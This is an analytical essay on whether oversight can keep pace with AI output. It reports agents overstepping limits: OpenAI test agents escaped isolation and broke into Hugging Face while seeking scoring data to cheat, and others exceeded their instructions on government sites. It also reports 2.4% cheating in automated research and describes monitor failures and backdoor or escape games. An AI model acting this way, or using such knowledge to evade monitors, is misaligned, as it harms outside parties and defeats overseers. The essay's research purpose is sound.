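Seventeen audits are enough to detect a failure rate of 25% whether a company has 200 projects or 20,000. People can therefore keep up with any volume of AI output by sampling it when problems are widespread, but sampling doesn't work for rare ones. If one project in 10,000 contains sabotage, 17 random audits have less than a 0.2% chance of including it. The argument that AI output will outrun human review is therefore much stronger for a single disastrous fault than for a general decline in quality.

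Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet, and they could fail. Staff might cram for the meeting, and auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail it. A team can also understand its design well yet miss one malicious line. The proposal still seems worth a trial, because a few dozen interviews would cost very little and nobody knows what the results would be.

### The Hugging Face incident

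In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could find and exploit security weaknesses, and some of the tasks it set were impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

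Wijk and colleagues did not examine why OpenAI failed to stop the agents. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the terms agreed with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. The account of the monitoring failure therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI already had software that reads its models' reasoning and reports signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. The version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one team also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who later handled a related security problem did not grasp its importance. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios'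 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

This is weaker evidence for the supply premise than it might seem. At one message a minute, one person would have needed about 146 working days to read all 70,000. The agents sent them over roughly five days, so about 30 people could have kept up. OpenAI could have afforded that many reviewers, and its software could have done most of the reading. OpenAI had oversight capacity it did not use, and its staff misjudged some of the warnings they did get. People make such mistakes even when they have plenty of capacity, though a large volume of output probably makes the mistakes more likely.

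Afterwards, however, there was too much for people to review on their own. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long records of what individual agents had done. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable and which used about $400,000 in computing credits.

The agents took some private data and passwords from Hugging Face and got deep into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says they did not affect its customers' data. The harm was far from catastrophic, but the incident supports a modest form of the harm premise, that unwatched AI systems can harm people outside the company that runs them.

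OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Because the monitoring grows with the output, it doesn't fall behind as human readers do, but the people who answer the alarms still might. If one agent run in 1,000 sets off a false alarm, 10,000 runs a day produce ten alarms, and a million produce 1,000. At half an hour each, the 1,000 alarms would take more than 60 people a full working day.

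### The pauses of 2026

The response premise is already at least partly false, because companies have stopped some of their work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

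In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI had just disclosed several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. In one case they reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

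A pause does lasting good only if the team can check more afterwards. In the backlog example, a team that stops new work after 30 days needs another 33 days to clear the queue. If 209 items a day then start arriving again, a month later the queue is as long as it was before the pause. OpenAI used its first pause to extend monitoring and isolate its test systems better, but by late September it had decided that it needed more safeguards.

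Many people doubt that voluntary pauses will last, because a company that stops loses ground to rivals that carry on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew that contrast in August. How much ground the company loses depends heavily on the length of the pause. If capability doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks falls about 8% behind, which it can probably tolerate. After six months, its rivals' systems would be 2.8 times as capable as its own. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that companies will stop briefly after an embarrassing incident, but give little evidence of whether they would stop for as long as a hard problem might take to solve.

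The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace across the industry. Bodkin and colleagues list some of the proposals for this, including checkpoints that depend on what models can do, limits on computing power for capabilities research, and a compulsory delay before companies may use a new model for AI research. They expect competition to weaken voluntary rules, including their own audits, and think legal requirements on all the leading companies would be the strongest remedy. President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

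The courts may push companies in the same direction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If California wins, releasing or testing unmonitored systems could become more expensive than pausing.

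## Using AI systems to oversee AI systems

If people can't read everything that AI systems produce, other AI systems might read it for them. A developer can run another AI reviewer for each new AI programmer, much as telephone companies replaced switchboard operators with automatic equipment. Oversight capacity would then grow along with AI output, and the supply premise of the oversight argument would be false. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, particularly when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees.

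Extra copies help only with volume, though. If one AI reviewer can't see a certain flaw, a thousand copies will miss it too.

### When checking can keep up

AI oversight works under two conditions. Checking the work must be easier than producing it, and the overseer must be reliable.

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 97 × 89 is right takes only seconds. Similarly, a simple program can check a formal proof line by line, however capable its author. Checking software for security flaws is harder, because a reviewer has to look everywhere, while an attacker needs only one hidden flaw.

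Much safety research is even harder to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, which take judgement. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves, so a reviewer of that time would have approved a paper that assumed it existed. Experiments eventually corrected the mistake, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may learn of its mistake only after releasing the model.

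A reliable overseer catches most faults and reports them honestly. It also needs different blind spots from the system it checks, which is harder to achieve when developers build both with similar data and methods.

### Elo ratings for overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it. It rates both sides with the Elo system from chess, in which the lower-rated side wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)), where gap is the difference between the two ratings.

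| Gap in rating | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

In each game, every model got one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

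They expected skill at a game to depend on general capability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a player can't play at all, like a toddler at chess, and a little more capability makes no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line:

skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where g is general capability, E₁ is the skill of a player who can't play, and α is the number of points of skill gained per point of capability. Above g₂, skill stops rising, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

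To test this, they used a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers and then 21, so even a more intelligent opponent cannot win. The ratings roughly followed the three stages, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

Whether oversight keeps up then depends mainly on the difference between the two slopes, as the crossing date in a race argument depends on the difference between two rates. Suppose a guard and its opponent are evenly matched, and developers raise the general capability of both by 1,000 points. If the guard gains 0.8 points of skill for each point of capability and the opponent gains one, the opponent ends up 200 points ahead and the guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slopes are swapped, the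 guard's chance rises to 76%.

### The four games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games. In Mafia, one of six players is secretly eliminating the other five, who try to work out who it is. In Debate, two AI debaters argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program and another model inspects the program. The altered program must still pass its normal tests but give a wrong answer to an input that the first model chooses. In Wargames, an AI at an imaginary company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third AI narrates what happens.

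| Game | Guard's skill as capability rises | Opponent's skill as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises faster |
| Wargames | Rises | Flat |

In three of the four games, general capability helped the guard more. The exception, Backdoor Code, is also the closest to the work AI systems now do most. Stronger attackers in that game more often produced a fault that worked at all, but guards caught their working faults about as often as those written by weaker models.

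### A chain of overseers

In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. This might spare a weak overseer from having to supervise a much stronger system directly. Adding steps makes the gap in capability at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed.

The effect is easy to calculate if each point of general capability adds one point of skill on both sides. Let D be the total gap in capability and n the number of steps. Let A be the guard's head start, meaning how many points of skill it leads by when the two sides are equally capable. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

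[1/(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

With a total gap of 400 points:

| Guard's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Without a head start, splitting the gap into two equal steps raises the guard's chance of winning each step from 9% to 24%, but it has to win both, and its chance of doing that is 6%. With a head start of 400 points, the guard is level with its opponent if there is a single step. If there are two, it is 200 points ahead in each, so it wins each step 76% of the time and both 58% of the time.

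Nesting helps more with large gaps. If the gap is 1,200 points and the head start is 400, a single step succeeds 1% of the time and six steps succeed 19% of the time, the highest rate any number of steps can reach. So nesting can raise a very low success rate, but it works well only in games that already favour the guard.

Engels and colleagues applied the same method to the slopes they had measured. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general capability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell further for stronger opponents. The rate for Debate is close to the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. Wargames has the lowest rate even though its slopes favour the guard, so the guard there must start well behind.

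Developers would also have to repeat the exercise for each new generation of models. If each generation has a 10% chance of escaping oversight for good, the chance that none has escaped falls below half after seven. With a new generation every four months, that takes a little over two years. If the chance is 1% per generation, it takes 23 years. For comparison, American safety standards call for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core.

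### What the games leave out

The success rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the strongest of the 14 models was only 274 points above the weakest on Chatbot Arena. Engels and colleagues played the games in early 2025, with models far weaker than today's. They also tested only single steps and calculated the success rates for chains by assuming that the steps are independent. In practice, one step's failure could make the next step more likely to fail, or the same good method could make all of them succeed.

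Simulated escapes also differ from real ones. The opponents tried to deceive because a prompt told them to, and a model that had learned deception in training might do it better. The Wargames results also depend partly on the narrator's habits. For example, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently borrowed from a chatbot website, appeared in 12% of the stories. In Debate, two advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other.

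Some omissions favour the opponent, such as a real developer's ability to test the same model thousands of times, shut it down, or read its reasoning as it works. The ability to read a model's reasoning may not last, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

### People at the start of the chain

People have to decide which model to trust first, and they are bad at judging an adviser who knows more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. They got about 55% right on their own and 71% with the model's help. The model alone got 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

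In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also got the model's suggestions about what to look up. That half got 73% right, the other half got 74%, and the model again got 75%. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, neither group did better than it would have by accepting the model's answers. Both groups also became more confident in the model's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong.

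A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had produced more hopeful results, with people working with a model doing better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. Participants in the newer studies were not specialists, though, and the models were old ones from OpenAI. One encouraging result was that people who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, although this came from an exploratory analysis and needs replication.

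### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems can also make other models safer, which leaves overseers with less to catch. Researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several tests, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a further test whose existence was hidden from the agents. The methods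 still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The AI methods also beat the ideas of 28 human safety researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours, on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, which suggests this kind of work could expand very quickly.

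One experiment resembled a step of nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against Sonnet's 156). After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The early version's score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it had already had some safety training, and the capability gap between Sonnet and Opus was tiny.

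Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that someone can already measure. An agent has no score to improve if nobody has written a test for the fault. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment on them would also take days. They therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback comes faster. If they are right, automating both kinds of research could widen the gap between capability and alignment.

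They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was harmless, such as submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so the count leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 didn't recognise.

### Errors that overseer and overseen share

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

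An AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their right answers wrong when it is mistaken. An AI overseeing a stronger system would therefore miss some real faults and flag good work as faulty.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. The simplest version of such a measure is

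k = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of questions, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this to take account of which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Among 130 models, the overlap rose with capability.

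They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Meta model to be right 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Meta model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. Suppose the official answer to 3% of questions is wrong. If a model scores 60%, those questions can account for at most 3 of the 40 percentage points it loses. If it scores 90%, they could account for 3 of the 10. More capable models would then appear to share more errors, because they give the same correct answers to questions whose official answers are wrong. Faulty keys probably can't explain all of the overlap, or why judges favour models related to them, but they make the trend with capability less certain.

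Even a modest overlap in what reviewers miss severely limits how much extra reviewers can help. In the table, a single AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. The last column assumes that half of these are invisible to every reviewer.

| Number of AI reviewers | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
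| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Shared errors can also make a body of research look much stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each paper's result is three times as likely for an honest model as for a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have reported the same results for a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 21, even though no single paper contains an obvious mistake.

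Bowkis and colleagues think that AI research will be more prone than human research to shared errors that go unnoticed. Copies of one model share their training, and training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people don't notice. Human reviewers also have shared blind spots, as physicists' belief in the aether shows, but AI systems could produce far more papers for reviewers to misjudge.

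### What would decide between the two views

Optimists about AI oversight expect overseers to improve with the systems they watch. Each new model can help oversee the next, so the gap between overseer and system need never get large, and developers can run as many copies of an overseer as they can pay for. A supervisor also doesn't have to know everything its student knows. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, models that started at 75.1% accuracy learned from the answers of smaller, specially trained models that scored 79.2%. The larger models ended at 82.5%, and the gains were larger when supervisor and student had made different mistakes.

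Pessimists reply that much of this growth in checking is illusory. If the overseer shares the blind spots of the system it watches, making it faster and cheaper only means that it approves the same errors sooner. The optimists seem to have the better case where something outside the models can determine whether the work is correct, such as a proof checker or a test the agents never saw. For fuzzy judgements about whether a model is safe, neither side has much direct evidence.

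Researchers could test the two views by giving several overseers work that contains known faults and counting the faults that all of them miss. Testing one overseer isn't enough, because both columns in the table of reviewers start at 20% and differ only when reviewers work together. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, using the stronger models both to produce the work and to check it. Oversight is keeping up if the share of faults that every overseer misses stays low or falls. The pessimists are right if that share rises while each overseer's own test scores improve.

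The hard part is finding faults that researchers can be sure about in work that is difficult to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results are too recent for the models to have learned, and questions that a specialist can settle but the overseer can't. They also propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in papers and another team try to find them.

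Such tests need to be large. Overseers would have to catch about 300 faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, and about 30,000 in a row to show that they miss fewer than 1 in 10,000. The faults would also have to resemble those that a capable model would make or hide by itself.

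## What a record of failed predictions can show

Many critics of AI warnings think the record of failed predictions nearly settles the matter. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Paul Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Both men seemed scientific and persuaded intelligent people. Ehrlich's ideas also harmed people through forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. It argues that because Ehrlich was wrong, readers should expect Yudkowsky to be wrong too, and should beware of his remedies, which include destroying unauthorised data centres by airstrike.

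The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places AI after a century of failed predictions about war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI as one series, though it adds that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs separate evaluation.

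People accused of exaggerating the danger of AI reply that earlier technologies never attracted this kind of warning from experts. Victorian doctors thought the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, but no body of scientists argued that trains would end humanity. When a few people feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists explained why it wouldn't. With AI, some of the field's most cited researchers are worried themselves.

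They also say that critics rarely cite an AI catastrophe that a credible person predicted for a date now past. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong before 2043. In 2023 some groups proposed strict rules for models no larger than ones already in use without causing harm, but proposing a precaution is different from predicting a disaster.

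This answers the comparison with trains well, but it is weaker against the comparison with Ehrlich. He was a Stanford biologist and many scientists shared his worry, so expert worry alone doesn't set AI apart. A better reply is that Ehrlich predicted famine whatever anyone did, while Yudkowsky says what will happen if somebody builds superhuman AI. Pessimists Archive calls both men fatalists, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint that Yudkowsky wants governments to do so much.

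### Which past cases to count

Anyone who discounts AI warnings because earlier ones failed is using a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar, and its base rate, the share in which the predicted outcome happened. A simple way to turn a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule. If the outcome happened in s of n cases, the estimate for the next case is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

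The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It amounts to adding one success and one failure to the record, so the estimate is never zero, even for something that hasn't happened yet. Two successes in 20 cases give an estimate of 3/22, or about 14%.

The argument that AI output will outrun human oversight fits at least three reference classes. The counts in the table are invented to show how much the choice of class matters.

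| Reference class | Outcome counted | Cases | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions of doom | Civilisation ends | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
| Race arguments with numbers and a date | Serious harm, for the predicted reason | 2 of 20 | 14% |
| Warnings that institutions will fail to keep up with a technology | Serious harm | 8 of 20 | 41% |

The widest class groups comet scares and prophecies with computer models. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, objects that predicting an apocalypse out of nothing is very different from arguing that one will follow from particular human decisions and habits. This class is also easy to manipulate. Finding another 1,800 failed doomsday prophecies would lower the estimate from 0.5% to 0.05% without adding any information about AI.

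The narrowest classes have the opposite fault. Of the cases in the earlier sections, northern cod and Lombardy's intensive-care beds had both a limit and late or misleading signals, and both ended badly. With two bad outcomes in two cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 75% chance that the next such case will end badly. But anyone who defines a class after seeing which cases went wrong can get almost any number they like.

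The estimate also depends on how people count failures. Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (Human Progress, 2025). If each appearance counts as a failed prediction, 20 failures give an estimate of 1/22, or 4.5%. If the appearances all repeated one argument, they count as a single failure, which gives 1/3. The second estimate is too vague to be useful, but that vagueness correctly reflects having only one independent case.

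The outcome also needs a definition, and the three rows of the table don't share one. A 41% chance of serious harm, for example, is different from a 41% chance of extinction. Mueller cites a British prime minister who warned after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed something like 40 million Europeans, so the warning correctly predicted a catastrophe even though European civilisation survived.

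Even a well-chosen base rate is only a starting point. Suppose someone starts at 14%, or odds of 3 to 19, and then finds evidence three times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 9 to 19, or 32%. From a base rate of 0.5%, the same evidence raises the probability to only 1.5%. Joe Carlsmith tried to weigh both the specific argument and the record of similar claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He argued through the premises one by one but says he also "hazily" included outside-view doubts, meaning doubts based on that record. In 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%. Discounting for past failures therefore doesn't have to bring the estimate close to zero, though nobody can check how large a discount he applied.

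The best way to choose a reference class is probably to ask why past warnings failed. Ehrlich's failed because hungry countries could see the shortage and plant breeders could fix it in time. A warning about AI deserves a similar discount to the extent that overseers can also see the problem and fix it in time. If they miss it, or if a remedy takes years while output doubles every few months, we can learn much less from the comparison with food.

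### Which warnings people remember

A count of right and wrong warnings is unreliable if the list of cases is biased, and people don't remember warnings at random. Suppose that 30 of 100 warnings were right and 70 were wrong. A writer looking for amusing failures has heard of half of the wrong ones but only a tenth of the right ones, which have become ordinary history or technical footnotes. The writer's list has 35 failures and 3 successes. Laplace's rule then gives a success rate of (3 + 1)/(38 + 2), or 10%, when the true rate is 30%.

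The bias can also run the other way. People who warn about AI like to recall experts whom everyone ignored until it was too late, but many forgotten reports predicted shortages that never came. A collection of only failed predictions, or only correct ones, can't show how often such predictions come true.

One of the most popular examples of a failed prediction seems to be invented. In the story, a writer in *The Times* of London estimated in 1894 that nine feet of horse manure would bury every street in the city in 50 years. An international planning conference in New York supposedly broke up in 1898 after three days instead of ten, because no delegate could see a solution. The story ends with cars replacing horses and the problem disappearing.

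The horse-manure story appears in FEE's *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), where the historian Stephen Davies used it to argue that forecasts of doom overlook how people respond to incentives. He cited sources for the number of horses but none for the article or for the conference's collapse. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, reports a search for earlier references to the panic that found none. A planning meeting apparently took place at about that time, but nobody has produced minutes showing that it ended in despair.

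*The Times* looked into the matter itself, and in 2018 its columnist Rose Wild reported that the paper had never printed such a prediction. That is stronger evidence than one enthusiast's failed search. In *The Impossible Battle against Fake News*, Bardi (2018) says he had reached the same conclusion two years earlier. He belongs to the Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, so he has a reason to dislike a story that mocks forecasters, but the newspaper's denial doesn't depend on him.

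By then the story had been widely repeated. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, printed the sentence in quotation marks as a warning from *The Times*. *The Big Crapple*, an article by the design podcast 99% Invisible, now carries a correction saying that details repeated by the *New Yorker*, the *Wall Street Journal* and several books "have proven to be unsubstantiated". Davies had complained that prophets of doom rely on people not checking the record of their predictions, but for years hardly anyone checked his own account.

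New York's manure problem was real. 99% Invisible puts the city's horses at 150,000 or more in 1880, each producing 22 pounds of manure a day, or 3.3 million pounds in total. The manure bred flies that spread disease. People who took the problem seriously helped solve it, but the popular version leaves them out, and Davies's subtitle describes the problem as solving itself. In the late 1800s the city hired an engineer, George Waring, who pushed for laws that made owners stable their horses at night, and sent out crews to collect the manure and sell it as fertiliser. Cars did not outnumber horses in New York until 1912. Nautilus' *Did Cars Save Our Cities from Horses?* concludes that social progress did as much as technology to end the pollution.

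Something similar happens in Boudry's essay. He gives Sherwood Rowland as an example of the gloom of the 1970s, because Rowland told his wife that his work on ozone probably meant the end of the world. Later, Boudry praises the treaty that banned the chemicals Rowland had warned about. He also writes that no prediction of resource depletion since the 1970s has come true, which overlooks the collapse of the Newfoundland cod stocks.

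Counting heeded warnings like Rowland's as correct can raise a base rate considerably. Suppose that in 2 of 20 cases the catastrophe happened, and in 3 more people prevented it. Laplace's rule gives a 14% chance that such a warning ends in catastrophe, but a 27% chance that the danger is real, since the 3 prevented cases then count as successes too. Someone deciding whether to act on a warning needs the second figure, because other people's preventive action has already lowered the first.

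It is often hard to say which warnings belong in that group. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and very little went wrong when the year changed. Countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the alarm was excessive, although those countries were partly using software that others had already repaired.

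### Predictions that would leave no one to look back

Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Suppose the people on each of 1,000 planets face a 30% chance of extinction this century, and those on each of another 1,000 face a 1% chance. A hundred years later, people survive on about 700 of the more dangerous planets and 990 of the safer ones. All of them have a long list of failed predictions of extinction and no successful ones.

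Survivors might still learn a little from having survived. Someone who began with no idea which kind of planet they lived on could lower their estimate of being on a dangerous one from 50% to 41%, the share of dangerous planets among the survivors. Some philosophers would reject even this small change, because a survivor could not have observed anything else. Either way, the absence of a past extinction rules out a history of extremely high risk but doesn't distinguish well between a modest risk and a tiny one.

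The same effect gives forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a warning that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores predictions, are probably too optimistic about human survival because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

The survival effect applies only to predictions of catastrophes that almost nobody would survive, though, so it can't explain away most failed race arguments. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have been alive to say that Ehrlich was right.

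The usual reply is that smaller catastrophes can be counted. If some hazard had a 10% chance per century of killing everyone, and events that killed a tenth of humanity were ten times as common, about one such event should occur per century, and people would remember it. Butterick's essay is mainly about a 1988 book by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who studied such smaller cases. Tainter found that complex societies had often collapsed, meaning that they quickly lost much of their established organisation. He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and rules. The costs keep rising while each addition brings less benefit, until a shock that the society could once have survived destroys it.

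These collapses are evidence that catastrophe on the scale of a society is fairly normal. Extending that to the whole world takes a further assumption, because past collapses were local and other societies carried on. Tainter thought the next collapse would be global because modern societies depend closely on one another. If he is right, it would be worse than the local record suggests, but it could also be less likely, since connected societies can help each other.

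For AI, the smaller events so far are incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which did limited damage. A sceptic can fairly say that a technology on the way to killing everyone should have done more harm by now. Many people who worry about AI answer that a capable system with bad aims would avoid small attacks, because these would warn people and get it shut down. That is possible, but if they expect few small catastrophes, they can't count a run of them in their favour either, and they need to offer some other way to test their view.

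### Undated predictions and moved dates

According to Pessimists Archive, Ehrlich still thought at 90 that his only mistake was the dates. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of his, who asked how many years the world has to go on not ending before someone admits that the reason for expecting it to end was wrong.

How much a record of failed predictions counts against a forecaster depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose one person says the chance of catastrophe is 10% every year, and another says it is zero. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds that the first person is right, rather than the second, by 0.9, so it takes 22 years for those odds to fall tenfold. If the first person says 1% a year, it takes 229 years.

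Some of the warnings of 2026 are closer to the second kind. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at over 10%. If a reader starts out thinking that 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be the better estimate, ten safe years should only lower the chance they give Hubinger's figure from 50% to 47%. Hubinger's former colleague Jacob Coxon said that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. His statement gives a date but no probability, so it could be disproved only by evidence about what those people believe, not by humanity surviving past that date.

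Yudkowsky has often declined to give dates, but he came close when he said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of them would reach it by about 2028. If they do, his critics will count the remark as a failed prediction. Strictly it won't be one, since he allowed for their survival, but his phrasing will be partly to blame for the misunderstanding.

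When a forecaster moves a date, the fair method is to count the first prediction as a miss and the new one as a fresh prediction. It also matters whether the forecaster explains which premise changed. The revised forecast that moved the exhaustion of training text from 2024 to 2028 included new estimates of the stock and the method behind them, whereas Ehrlich kept his argument and changed only the date. One missed date proves little about a forecaster's method. Three misses in a row on predictions given an 80% chance are stronger evidence, because if the 80% were right and the predictions were independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

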